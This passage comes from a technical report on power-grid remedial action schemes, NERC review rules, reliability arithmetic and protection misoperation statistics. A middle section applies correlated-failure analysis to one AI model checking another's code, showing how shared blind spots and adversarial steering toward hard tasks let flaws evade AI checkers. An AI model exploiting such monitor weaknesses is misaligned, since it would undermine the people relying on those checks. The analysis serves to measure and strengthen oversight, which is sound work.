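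Review is less independent once a scheme is in service. The planning coordinator does the five-year evaluation, although NERC lists planning coordinators among the organizations whose business relationships could create a conflict of interest. Owners analyze their own schemes' operations and must send the results to the reliability coordinator only if they find a deficiency. An owner that wrongly concludes its scheme worked well may therefore never have to justify that conclusion to anyone outside the company, unless an auditor asks.

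### Checks after the scheme enters service

The five-year evaluation is needed because the grid changes. NERC gives the example of a scheme that disconnects a group of customers. If their demand grows, the scheme will disconnect more load than the planners studied, and a false operation that was once harmless may overload other equipment. The evaluation can confirm the scheme, show what needs to change, or justify retiring it. According to Texas RE (2025), the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, the first evaluations were due by January 1, 2026.

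Approval does not expire. MISO proposed requiring each scheme to be renewed every five years, but FERC saw no reliability reason for this, since the evaluation already has to end in one of the three results. If the evaluation is late under PRC-012-2, the scheme keeps running and the planning coordinator has violated the standard, whereas under a renewal rule the scheme would lose its permission to operate. Letting the scheme run is reasonable when the grid may be unsafe without it, but would be harder to justify for an automatic action that the organization could do without.

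After each operation, the owner must determine whether grid conditions justified triggering the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it caused any unintended or harmful effects. Owners need to assess the scheme's response and its effectiveness separately, because a scheme can respond as designed and still not help. They must also analyze cases in which the scheme should have acted and didn't, which are easier to overlook because there was no action to review.

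An owner may take 120 days to analyze a false operation and another six months to submit a plan to correct it, so ten months can pass before a plan exists. NERC sets no deadline for the repair itself. It relies on the grid's operators, who can restrict power flow through the area until the scheme works properly. An owner that is losing revenue to such a restriction has a strong incentive to make the repair quickly.

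The tests in R8 check that the whole scheme works with its actual settings and logic. Owners may test it in segments, and a correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the parts that acted. Six years is a long time between tests, and NERC acknowledges that some regions used to test much more often, in some cases annually. NERC describes the interval as a compromise between the work of testing and the risk that a hidden fault will go unnoticed. R8 is also the only one of the nine requirements whose violation NERC rates as high risk. The first six-year period ends at the start of 2027.

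The register in R9 lets neighboring companies see which schemes could affect them. It lists each scheme's purpose, the conditions that trigger it and what it does, including the most load or generation it can disconnect.

### What if the scheme is wrong?

The most important part of the review is a pair of tests that assume something in the scheme has broken.

In the first test, one component malfunctions and the scheme acts when nothing is wrong. The grid must still meet five conditions:

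- It remains stable.
- No cascade occurs.
- No equipment exceeds its applicable rating.
- Voltages settle within the limits that planners set for the period after a failure.
- Voltages also stay within acceptable limits while they are still changing.

At the example plant, this means needlessly disconnecting three or four units while both lines are working. Planners simulate whether the grid can cope with suddenly losing 300 or 400 MW of generation.

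In the second test, the scheme is needed and one component fails. The grid must still perform as well as NERC's planning standard requires for the original event. If the plant's only controller failed, 800 MW would flow onto a line that can carry 500 MW, so the design does not pass. The owner could install a second controller or another automatic backup. NERC also accepts manual backup if operators can finish the job before the time limit on the line's short-term rating expires.

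The planning standard sets no performance requirements for extreme events, so a scheme that guards against one may fail when it is needed without breaking the rules. It must still meet all five conditions if it acts when it shouldn't. This seems sensible, because the grid would have been at risk during an extreme event without the scheme, while a false operation could cause damage on an ordinary day.

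However, the first test in PRC-012-2 covers only inadvertent operations that a single malfunctioning component could cause. An earlier version of the standard required the grid to withstand an inadvertent operation without specifying a cause. NERC narrowed the test so that designers could pass by preventing the false operation, for instance by requiring several devices to give the same signal before the scheme acts. As a result, a scheme could pass even if its full action at the wrong moment would black out a region, as long as no single component could trigger it.

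That leaves out some plausible causes, such as two components failing together, a worker making a mistake during a test, or two controllers running the same faulty logic. The reviewer's checklist covers whether the owner has identified the effects of incorrect operation in general, but the owner only has to identify them. The five conditions apply only to the single-component case.

### The limited-impact tier

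A reliability coordinator can exempt a scheme from both tests by designating it "limited impact" if neither a wrong action nor a failure to act could cause or contribute to a cascade, an uncontrolled breakup of the grid, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations. These schemes still need approval before they enter service, and the five-year evaluation has to confirm that the designation still fits. NERC allows the exemption because it believes backup equipment would complicate small schemes without making the grid much more reliable. WECC nevertheless encourages owners to design limited-impact schemes to survive the failure of one component.

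A typical example is a scheme that disconnects some customers or generators to relieve an overloaded line. Its owner has to show that the grid can tolerate the scheme disconnecting them unnecessarily. If the scheme fails to act, the line is allowed to exceed its rating as long as the harm stays within an area that studies have defined in advance.

"Limited" describes the effect on the main grid. Another of NERC's examples is a scheme that protects a contained area from voltage collapse. If the scheme fails, people in that area may lose power, but it can still qualify as limited.

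NERC based the tier on two regional classifications, and schemes that already had either one received the new designation automatically:

- In the West, a "local area protection scheme" was one whose failure to operate would not break WECC's performance rules, cost 300 MW or more of load, or cost 1,000 MW or more of generation.
- In the Northeast, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC) used "Type III" for a scheme whose misoperation or failure to operate would have no significant adverse effect outside the local area. Significant effects included instability, emergency limits on voltage or line loading being broken, and an unacceptable loss of load.

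The western definition, as NERC quotes it, covers only failure to operate. A scheme could therefore have entered the lighter tier without anyone classifying it according to the damage it could do by acting wrongly. The first five-year evaluations had to cover both kinds of error, so they should have caught any such cases, although NERC lets planning coordinators decide how to carry out the evaluations.

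Both regions have since changed their rules. WECC now uses the 300 MW and 1,000 MW figures to decide which schemes need review by its specialist panel in addition to the coordinator, and it applies them to wrong operations as well as missed ones. A scheme also goes to the panel if its equipment spans several coordinators' areas, if a coordinator asks, or if an error could disturb voltage or frequency too much in another area. This is separate from the limited-impact decision, so a scheme no longer gets the exemption by falling below 300 MW. In the Northeast, NPCC's members approved revised rules in October 2025, according to *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025), a notice from Ontario's grid operator, IESO.

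### FERC's questions about the lighter tier

Before approving the standard, FERC asked in its proposal (Federal Register, 2017) whether the tier's exemption could weaken a limit in NERC's planning standard. For certain failures, that standard lets planners disconnect no more than 75 MW of "non-consequential" load, meaning customers whom the failed equipment was not supplying. FERC also asked how the regions ensured that their local schemes complied. The concern was understandable, since the western definition allowed losses of almost 300 MW.

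NERC replied that the exemption applied only to the two component tests, and that planners had to count every scheme when they checked the 75 MW limit. FERC adopted this explanation in Order No. 837, the 2017 decision that approved the standard.

The order also left open whether planners may assume that all schemes work properly. Several grid operators and a committee representing the New England states wanted FERC to confirm that they may, but FERC declined to interpret the planning standard in that proceeding. If they may, a limited-impact scheme can meet the 75 MW limit on paper even though the limit might not hold if the scheme fails, and its owner does not have to protect it against the failure of a single part.

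FERC also asked whether NERC should add "limited impact" to its glossary. Bonneville thought it should, because the wording in the standard did not explain how these schemes differ from others. It proposed a definition based on whether a scheme affects only "the local area" that its owner defines. NERC and an association of electric companies replied that schemes vary too much for one definition. FERC agreed and added that only one standard uses the term.

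Bonneville was right that the wording is hard to apply, since "contribute to" a cascade could cover almost anything. But Bonneville's own definition would have let owners draw the boundary that decides whether they are exempt. The present rule leaves that judgment to the reliability coordinator, which makes the rule vaguer but harder for owners to exploit.

### Changes that need no approval

An approval is worth little if the owner can change the scheme afterwards. NERC requires a new review for changes to any of the following:

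- the conditions or events that the scheme monitors
- the actions it takes
- its hardware, except for like-for-like replacements
- its logic, except for corrections of existing errors
- its level of redundancy

Replacing an old relay with a modern programmable one needs review if the owner uses the new relay to add logic, but not if the new relay performs only the old one's functions.

Owners may also change set points without a new review if nothing else in the scheme has to change. In one of NERC's two examples, a study finds that a scheme should arm when the flow on two lines exceeds 450 MW instead of 500 MW. In the other, a scheme that disconnects customers to relieve a line starts to act at 1,100 amps instead of 1,000.

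The exemption has practical advantages. The first change makes the scheme ready sooner, and waiting four months for approval could leave the grid exposed. Some schemes also could not work without the exemption. The controllers at the Jim Bridger plant recalculate their thresholds several times a second, so a reviewer can approve only the method of calculation.

But a set point can matter as much as the logic. Suppose the owner of the example plant raises the arming level from 500 MW to 700 MW. The scheme still monitors the same lines and would take the same action, but if a line fails while the plant is producing 650 MW, the scheme will do nothing and the other line will carry 150 MW more than its limit. The change has disabled the scheme between 500 and 700 MW, where it is still needed. NERC's second example also raises a threshold, since the line has to carry 10% more current before the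 scheme acts.

NERC sets no maximum for such changes. The reviewer sees the original settings in the R1 file, but the standard does not require the owner to report new ones, and the register does not have to list detailed settings. The next five-year evaluation or an analysis after the scheme fails to act might reveal a bad change, but either could come years later.

The exemption for correcting errors in logic has a similar weakness. It makes sense for a wire connected to the wrong terminal, but in a programmable controller a correction can introduce a new error, and the owner decides whether a change is a correction or new logic.

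The line therefore seems safe for small adjustments that a study supports, but not for set-point changes in general. Under a better rule, the reviewer would approve a range for each set point, based on the studies in the file. The owner could change the value within that range at any time, but would need a new review to go outside it. The same rule would apply to the software from the start of this report that may disconnect a server when outgoing traffic exceeds a threshold. If an administrator can raise the threshold without limit, the software may never act, even though it still has permission.

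### How Australia's guidelines differ

The *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) from AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity market, are not binding, but they deal with wrong operations more thoroughly than PRC-012-2 does. Engineers consider three ways a scheme can go wrong: it fails to operate, it operates when it shouldn't, or it interacts badly with another scheme. They rate the consequences of each for equipment, customers' supply and compliance with the rules, from 1 (catastrophic) to 5 (immaterial). The worst of the nine ratings becomes the rating for the whole scheme.

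AEMO gives three examples. A scheme that lowers the output of a 200 MW generator to protect a line gets a 3, because the line would overload if the scheme failed. A scheme that disconnects up to 800 MW of generation gets a 2, because if it operated falsely, it could separate a region from the rest of the grid and leave more than 10% of the region's demand without power. The third scheme disconnects up to 600 MW of generation in one area and 600 MW of load in another to keep the two areas connected. It gets a 1, because its failure could cut off more than half of a region's demand.

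Engineers assign these ratings before considering any backup or duplicate equipment, then use them to decide how much protection each scheme needs. Schemes rated 1 or 2 need duplicate equipment and separate communication routes. AEMO also counts operations caused by a design error as false operations. A scheme that would cause a blackout if it acted wrongly therefore gets a severe rating even if no single component could trigger the wrong action, a case NERC's test can miss.

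AEMO also tries to keep schemes small and simple. As a guide, a single expected failure should not lead to the loss of more than 100 MW of generation, including the effect of any schemes that act, unless AEMO and the network company agree on a higher limit. A scheme for a particular plant should respond to no more than four local events and, unless it monitors a wide area, measure no more than four quantities. Jim Bridger's scheme, with up to 64 events, would far exceed this guideline. Where there is time, AEMO prefers to lower a generator's output rather than disconnect it, because the generator can then keep supporting voltage and return to full output sooner.

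Guidance in the two countries also differs on the operator's role. WECC lets dispatchers arm schemes by hand, while AEMO says schemes should generally not need operators to arm them or change their set points as conditions vary. Automatic arming removes the risk that someone forgets, but it requires the arming logic to be right, which is why NERC includes automatic arming in its test of what happens when one component fails.

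## Balancing false operations against missed ones

An automatic scheme can act when nothing is wrong, which is a false operation, or fail to act when the grid needs it, which is a missed operation. Engineers call resistance to the first error "security" and resistance to the second "dependability". Most changes that improve one make the other worse. For example, a shorter relay delay allows faster action but causes more trips on false readings. Lowering the current at which a scheme acts on an overload has a similar effect.

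How ready a scheme should be to act depends on what each error costs. Suppose the measurements suggest a probability p that action is necessary. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the harm from a false operation. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the harm from a missed one. Acting is therefore better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed operation would do nine times as much harm as a false one, the scheme should act whenever the probability of real trouble is above 10%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should act only when trouble is more likely than not.

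Both F and M change with the state of the grid. M is often close to zero when the grid is lightly loaded, which is why owners can leave many schemes disarmed then. F depends on spare generation. A grid with plenty of it can absorb the needless loss of a few hundred megawatts, but when reserves are short, the same mistake might pull frequency low enough to disconnect customers. A fixed threshold will therefore be too sensitive on some days and not sensitive enough on others.

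### The arithmetic of voting

Engineers can also change the balance by adding devices and choosing how many must agree. Let *a* be the probability that one device acts falsely in a given year, and *b* the probability that it fails to act when the grid needs it. Assume for now that the devices fail independently.

If either of two devices may trip the breaker, the pair misses only when both miss, so the probability of a miss falls from b to b². But a false signal from either one trips the breaker, so the probability of a false operation rises from a to 1 − (1 − a)², or about 2a. If both devices must agree, the probability of a false operation falls to a² and the probability of a miss rises to about 2b.

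When any two of three devices must agree, a false operation occurs if exactly two give false signals, with probability 3a²(1 − a), or if all three do, with probability a³. The total is 3a² − 2a³, and the same reasoning gives 3b² − 2b³ for misses. The table uses a = b = 0.01 only as an illustration.

| Arrangement | False operation | With a = 0.01 | Missed operation | With b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
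| One device | a | 0.01 | b | 0.01 |
| Either of two may trip | 2a − a² | 0.0199 | b² | 0.0001 |
| Both must agree | a² | 0.0001 | 2b − b² | 0.0199 |
| Two of three must agree | 3a² − 2a³ | 0.000298 | 3b² − 2b³ | 0.000298 |

A second device makes one error a hundred times rarer and the other about twice as common. A third makes both about 34 times rarer than with one device, but the owner has to buy and maintain it, and much of the benefit disappears whenever a device is out of service. If the two remaining devices must still agree, the probability of a missed operation is 0.0199, higher than with a single device.

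Equal values of *a* and *b* can also produce unequal numbers of errors. If the grid needs the scheme once every ten years, a single device with these values causes a false operation about once a century and misses a real event about once in a thousand years. A rarely needed scheme has far more opportunities to operate falsely than to miss a real event, which is a reason to favor security unless a miss would be much more harmful.

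For large schemes, WECC describes a design with two separate sets of three controllers. Each set acts when two of its three controllers agree, and either set can carry out the whole scheme alone. With the same values and six independent controllers, the probability of a false operation would be about 1 in 1,700, and that of a missed one about 1 in 11 million.

The second figure is too optimistic, because the two sets may share other equipment. According to WECC, utilities may send both sets' signals from the same microwave tower, and may power both sets from one station battery if they use separate fuses and an alarm. If the battery had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dead when the scheme had to operate, it would cause over 100 times as many misses as the controllers.

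### Over-tripping

A scheme can also allow for unreliable parts by disconnecting more than necessary. The example plant in the previous section trips four 100 MW units, although three would be enough. Suppose each unit has an independent 1% chance of not responding to its trip signal. A scheme that trips exactly three units falls short about 3% of the time. If it trips four, it falls short only when at least two fail to respond, or about 0.06% of the time.

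Unlike voting, which affects how often a scheme makes errors, over-tripping affects how much it disconnects. Over-tripping does not make false operations at the plant more frequent, but each one now removes up to 400 MW instead of 300. Nearly every correct operation also disconnects 100 MW more than necessary.

WECC suggests over-tripping for schemes that disconnect customers at several sites over communication links that have no backup. It also suggests over-tripping as a precaution against a stuck circuit breaker, with the scheme tripping extra generation equal to the largest unit or site that might fail to respond. The usual backup for a stuck breaker isolates the equipment around it, which may be too slow for a scheme that has to prevent instability.

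Over-tripping protects only against failures after the controller has sent its commands. If the controller itself fails, the number of units on the list makes no difference.

NERC warns that the margin can also disappear as demand changes. Suppose a scheme needs to disconnect 300 MW of customer load and disconnects four groups of 100 MW each. If the need grows to 350 MW, the scheme will again fall short if one group fails to disconnect.

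### When devices fail together

All of these figures assume independence, and a small departure from it can matter more than the number of devices. Suppose each device still misses 1% of the time, but one miss in ten has a cause that disables every device at once, such as a wrong setting that an engineer copied to all of them. A pair in which either device may trip then has a miss rate of about 0.0011, 11 times the rate in the table. Adding more devices barely helps, because the shared cause alone produces a miss rate of 0.001. The six-controller design's miss rate would rise from 1 in 11 million to about 1 in 1,000.

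Ghanem applies this reasoning to software that one AI model writes and another checks. The formula uses the letter *b* with a different meaning:

P = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

- **x** is a task, such as a program to write, drawn from the mix of tasks that the system faces in practice.
- **b(x)** is the probability that the builder's work on task x contains a flaw of a given kind.
- **t(x)** is the probability that the checker misses that flaw if it is there.
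- **E[b]** and **E[t]** are the averages of these probabilities over all tasks.
- **Cov(b, t)** is their covariance, which is positive when the builder tends to err on the same tasks on which the checker tends to miss flaws.
- **P** is the probability that the builder makes a flaw and the checker misses it.

Multiplying the two average error rates leaves out the covariance. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that this covariance is usually positive even for programmers who work separately, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that models with similar training have an additional problem, because if the model writing the code treats a mistake as normal, the model checking it will too.

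To measure this, Ghanem defines a coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = P_escape / (P_emit × P_miss)

P_escape is the share of the builder's outputs that contain a flaw and pass the checker. P_emit is the share that contain a flaw at all. P_miss is the share of flaws that the checker misses when someone other than the builder planted them. A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. The ratio can fall below 1 if the checker is especially good at catching the builder's typical mistakes.

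Suppose a builder works on 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are hard. It makes a flaw in 80 of the hard tasks and in 20 of the other 900, so 10% of its work is flawed. The checker has the same weaknesses. It misses 80% of flaws in hard tasks and one in 45 elsewhere, which also averages 10% over all tasks. Independence would let 10 of the 100 flaws through. In fact about 64 get through, nearly all of them in hard tasks:

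P = 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.0544 = 0.0644, so ρ ≈ 6.4

The checker was expected to catch 90 of the builder's 100 flaws, but it caught only 36. An organization that tested it only on flaws planted evenly across all the tasks would measure a 10% miss rate and think it was a good checker. A checker that missed 30% of flaws on every kind of task would do worse on that test but let through only 30 of the builder's flaws, compared with 64 for the first checker.

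An attacker can do more damage than these averages suggest. The formula assumes that tasks arrive in their usual mix, but someone who knows where the models are weak can steer them toward the hard tasks, where 64% of all outputs contain a flaw that the checker misses.

Correlation also reduces the number of extra misses that voting causes. When two devices must agree, the scheme misses more often than a single device would, because either one can block the action. If both fail on the same occasions, the scheme misses hardly more often than one device, but it also prevents hardly any false operations, so the owner gains little from buying the second device.

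### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They had 27 students write programs from the same specification, for a fictional system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using five AI coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its output with a reference program's.

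Twenty-seven programs never failed. Among the others, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of these failures came from a geometry error. Under the specification, programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different companies' models and in different languages made this mistake.

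Voting still reduced failures. The researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with the majority deciding each output, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But much of that improvement came from one program that failed 10,469 times and accounted for 218 of the original 387. The other two programs in its group usually outvoted it.

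The rest of the results suggest that voting did little about the shared mistake. When two programs in a group of three made it, they outvoted the correct one. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, the highest failure count for any group of three, then 5,406 of the groups contain at least two of them and fail 419 times each. Those failures alone give an average of 131 per group, almost exactly the average the researchers found. If so, voting reduced the shared mistake's average contribution from 157 failures to 131 and removed almost all other failures.

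The study used only one specification, and a different one might have produced fewer shared mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five.

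Five-program votes achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, this fell to 24%. Asking a model to reason step by step or to try an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so running the same model again with a new prompt is a poor substitute for using a different model. Five-program votes achieved 69% of the possible improvement when the programs came from the pair of models with the least similar failures.

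Programs can also look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the failures came from the same mistake. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged.

The researchers also report that failures overlap more on unusual inputs, such as very large numbers. That would be worrying, since a checker is most useful on cases that nobody anticipated. But their overlap score rises with the number of tests even when the underlying correlation stays the same. They used about twice as many tests for unusual inputs as for ordinary ones, which probably explains some of the increase.

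In both studies, choosing a good model worked at least as well as voting. No pair of models in Nogueira and colleagues' study beat the best single model, which had a reliability of 0.98. In the missile-interceptor experiment, none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the preliminary tests failed afterward. Voting mainly protects against choosing a bad model when an organization doesn't know in advance which one will do best.

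### Does the problem get worse as models improve?

The evidence on this is mixed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

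A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability from different developers and found higher similarity among the more accurate ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more correlated errors among accurate models, and among those from the same developer.

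Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code: their strongest models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker models shared. The results may conflict because one study had models write programs and the other had them choose from a list of answers, or because the studies used different models. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and Goel and colleagues' models are now old. Neither result reliably predicts how the best models of late 2026 would behave as a pair.

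Studies of models that evaluate other models' work are closer to Ghanem's concern, since checking is a different task from building. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Excluding a model from judging its own work therefore doesn't remove the bias.

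Choosing a judge from another company may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. If eight of ten judges prefer an answer but three of the eight share a blind spot, the vote is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated, though no fixed rule worked best in every case tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of model built to make decisions.

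*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of AI agents' work. The most encouraging result is that their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

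However, a low overlap does not prove that the judges are independent. If the figure means shared errors as a percentage of all errors made by either judge, two independent judges that were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%. An overlap of 16% would then be about three times the overlap expected by chance. The three judges still seem different enough for a second opinion to be useful, but an organization shouldn't multiply their error rates.

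Ghanem's recommendation to measure each pair of models fits this evidence better than a rule such as "use another vendor". Models from two vendors may have learned from the same public code, and two companies with separate staff and budgets may license the same model. Ghanem advises measuring ρ separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. Ghanem also hypothesizes that models that build, defend and attack software all share the same blind spots, but this remains untested.

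### Checks that do not depend on a model

Some checks avoid the shared blind spot because they don't rely on a model's sense of what looks right. A memory sanitizer, for instance, detects when a running program uses memory it shouldn't, whether or not a language model would have found the code suspicious. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification also doesn't depend on the programmer's intuition. Where such deterministic or formal checks exist, Ghanem prefers them to AI checkers.

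These tools detect only certain kinds of flaws. A tool that looks for memory errors will not detect that a program lets the wrong employee approve a payment. Fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs, find crashes but miss data leaks that don't cause a crash. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the AI checker missed 64 flaws. If half were memory errors that a sanitizer reliably caught, 32 would remain, and running the sanitizer again would not find them.

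A proof also depends on the specification being right. Some of the failures that Ron and colleagues recorded came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles, which some of the AI-written programs resolved differently from the reference program. A proof could show that a program follows either interpretation, but someone responsible for the system would have to decide which one it should follow.

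The same limitation applies to the security software from the start of this report. A simple counter can enforce a maximum of three disconnected servers an hour, regardless of how an AI model rates the threat. But someone still has to decide whether three is the right number, and the counter can't ensure that the software picks the right servers.

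## How often grid protection misoperates, and why

The previous section used invented error rates to show the arithmetic. Real rates are available because North American utilities report their protection equipment's errors to NERC every quarter. In the three regions covered below, the 2024 error rate ranged from 4.5% to 7.3% of operations. Unnecessary trips usually make up the great majority of errors, and human mistakes caused about four in ten errors across the continent.

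### What counts as a misoperation

NERC defines a misoperation as the failure of a "composite protection system" to operate as intended. The composite system is all the equipment that works together to protect one element, such as a line or transformer, including any duplicate relays. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, a study of the high-voltage grid from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the full definition. It covers three kinds of error:

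- **Failure to trip:** the protection does not act when it should.
- **Slow trip:** it acts so late that the protection of at least one other element has to operate too.
- **Unnecessary trip:** it acts when it should not.

NERC splits each kind into errors during a fault, such as a short circuit, and errors at other times, which makes six categories. In this report's terms, the first two kinds are missed operations and the third is a false operation.

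The misoperation count leaves out some errors. If one of two duplicate relays fails but the other clears the fault on time, the composite system has worked, so there is no misoperation. A trip that workers cause while testing or repairing equipment on site is also excluded. If the same protection system misoperates several times within 24 hours, the owner reports it once.

### How to read the misoperation rate

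The rate is a simple fraction:

misoperation rate = misoperations / all protection system operations

ReliabilityFirst oversees grid reliability in much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic area. In 2024, 133 of the 1,843 protection operations in its region, or 7.22%, were misoperations (Teafatiller, *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*).

A relay decides continuously whether to trip, and nearly always it correctly does nothing. The 7% figure leaves those correct decisions out of the denominator, so it isn't the share of a relay's decisions that are wrong. It also isn't a relay's chance of failing in a given year.

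The rate also depends on the weather. Suppose 20 relays misoperate every quarter because of worn parts. The rate is 5% in a stormy summer with 400 operations and 10% in a quiet winter with 200, although the equipment is no worse. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes this effect in its region, where rates are higher in the first and fourth quarters because protection systems operate less often. In the fourth quarter, for example, lightning and vegetation cause fewer outages.

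In the West, by contrast, the misoperation rate fell from 4.74% in 2023 to 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). But the report's counts by cause add up to more misoperations in 2024 (214) than in 2023 (196). The rate fell only because operations rose faster, from roughly 4,100 to 4,700.

Dividing the number of misoperations by the amount of equipment gives something closer to a failure frequency. The West has about 8,000 high-voltage lines, transformers and similar elements, so 214 misoperations in a year is about one for every 37 elements. This rate is a little too high for a typical line, because the 214 include errors on generators and other equipment not counted in the 8,000.

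### The latest figures

| Region | Period | Misoperations | Operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityFirst | 2024 | 133 | 1,843 | 7.22% |
| Western grid | 2024 | 214 | about 4,700 | 4.55% |
| Western grid | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53 | 1,223 | 4.3% |
| MRO (central US and parts of Canada) | 2024 | not given | not given | nearly 6% |

The quarterly figures come from WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). The MRO rate comes from Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. Bernhagen describes it as the region's lowest in six years and expected a similar rate for 2025.

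ReliabilityFirst has improved most clearly. Its misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and its misoperation rate was above 11% every year from 2016 through 2019. For the whole continent, NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) describes the rate as "slowly decreasing but statistically stable", which means the decline is too small to rule out chance.

Misoperations matter even though they are infrequent, because they are involved in more than half of serious grid events. In 2024, 34 of the 60 transmission events serious enough to meet NERC's criteria for analysis involved misoperations. In 2023, 46 of 70 did.

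In ReliabilityFirst's area, misoperation rates have ranged from about 12% to about 30% on 500 and 765 kilovolt (kV) lines, compared with 4.4% to 9.7% on 138 kV lines. ReliabilityFirst isn't very concerned about the larger lines because they have few misoperations, and it would rather reduce the count at 138 kV. That makes sense for lowering the total, but losing a 500 kV line generally does more damage to the grid than losing a 138 kV one.

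### Most misoperations are unnecessary trips

Sticht analyzed the reports that utilities submitted from 2016 to 2020. Unnecessary trips made up 95.5% of misoperations, failures to trip 3.1%, and slow trips 1.4%. Just over half of all misoperations were unnecessary trips during a fault on another element, and 43% were unnecessary trips with no fault.

One reason is that engineers usually set relays to favor dependability (tripping when they should) over security (not tripping when they shouldn't). If a relay trips a healthy line during a nearby fault, the grid loses one more line than necessary. If a relay fails to trip a faulted line, high current keeps flowing through expensive equipment, and relays farther away have to clear the fault. Duplicate relays also make missed faults less likely and unnecessary trips more likely when either relay can trip the line on its own.

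Relays also have more chances to trip falsely than to miss a fault. A relay has to trip for faults on its own line, but it must not trip during faults on neighboring lines or when there is no fault.

Unnecessary trips outnumber missed operations by about 21 to 1, but that doesn't prove that engineers have struck the right balance between the two. If a missed operation does more than 21 times as much harm on average as an unnecessary trip, missed operations still cause most of the harm.

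In 2024, NERC introduced a "misoperations impact score" to account for differences in severity. It combines the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the category of error into a number between 0.3034 and 1. One of the worst misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's area that year scored 0.94. Because of an error workers had left behind after a job, the protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, which could have damaged it.

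The score is useful for ranking cases but not for settling the question of balance, because the worst possible misoperation scores only 3.3 times as high as the mildest, and the real difference in harm could be far greater.

The fourth quarter of 2025 in the West shows why the kind of error matters. WECC gave the quarter a green rating because the overall misoperation rate was only 4.3%. But 6 of the 53 misoperations (11%) were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, more than twice the share that Sticht found. WECC noted that this was more than in a typical quarter and planned to look into it.

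### What causes them

Utilities choose a cause for each misoperation from a standard list. The table compares Sticht's data for North America with the western data for 2024. The western percentages are calculated from WECC's counts.

| Reported cause | What it means | North America, 2016–2020 | West, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | Engineers issued a wrong threshold, delay or other value | 23% | 41% |
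| Relay failure | The relay itself broke or malfunctioned | 19% | 14% |
| Communication failure | A signal between sites was lost or corrupted | 11% | 7% |
| AC system | The relay received bad current or voltage measurements | 10% | 8% |
| As-left error | Workers finished a job and left something wrong | 10% | 8% |
| Unknown | Nobody found the cause | 8% | 6% |
| Other | Known causes that fit no other category | 7% | 5% |
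| Design error | For example, drawings that show a connection backward | 5% | 5% |
| DC system | A battery or control circuit failed | 4% | 3% |
| Logic error | The relay's programmed logic was wrong | 3% | 3% |

Analysts usually classify incorrect settings, logic errors, design errors and as-left errors as human performance problems. On that basis, ReliabilityFirst attributes 39% of its misoperations from 2020 to 2024 to people, 44% to equipment, and 17% to unknown or other causes. Teafatiller gives the same split for 2024 alone. NERC put the human share at 43% across the continent in 2024, with incorrect settings accounting for 26 of those 43 percentage points. In the West, the human share was 57%.

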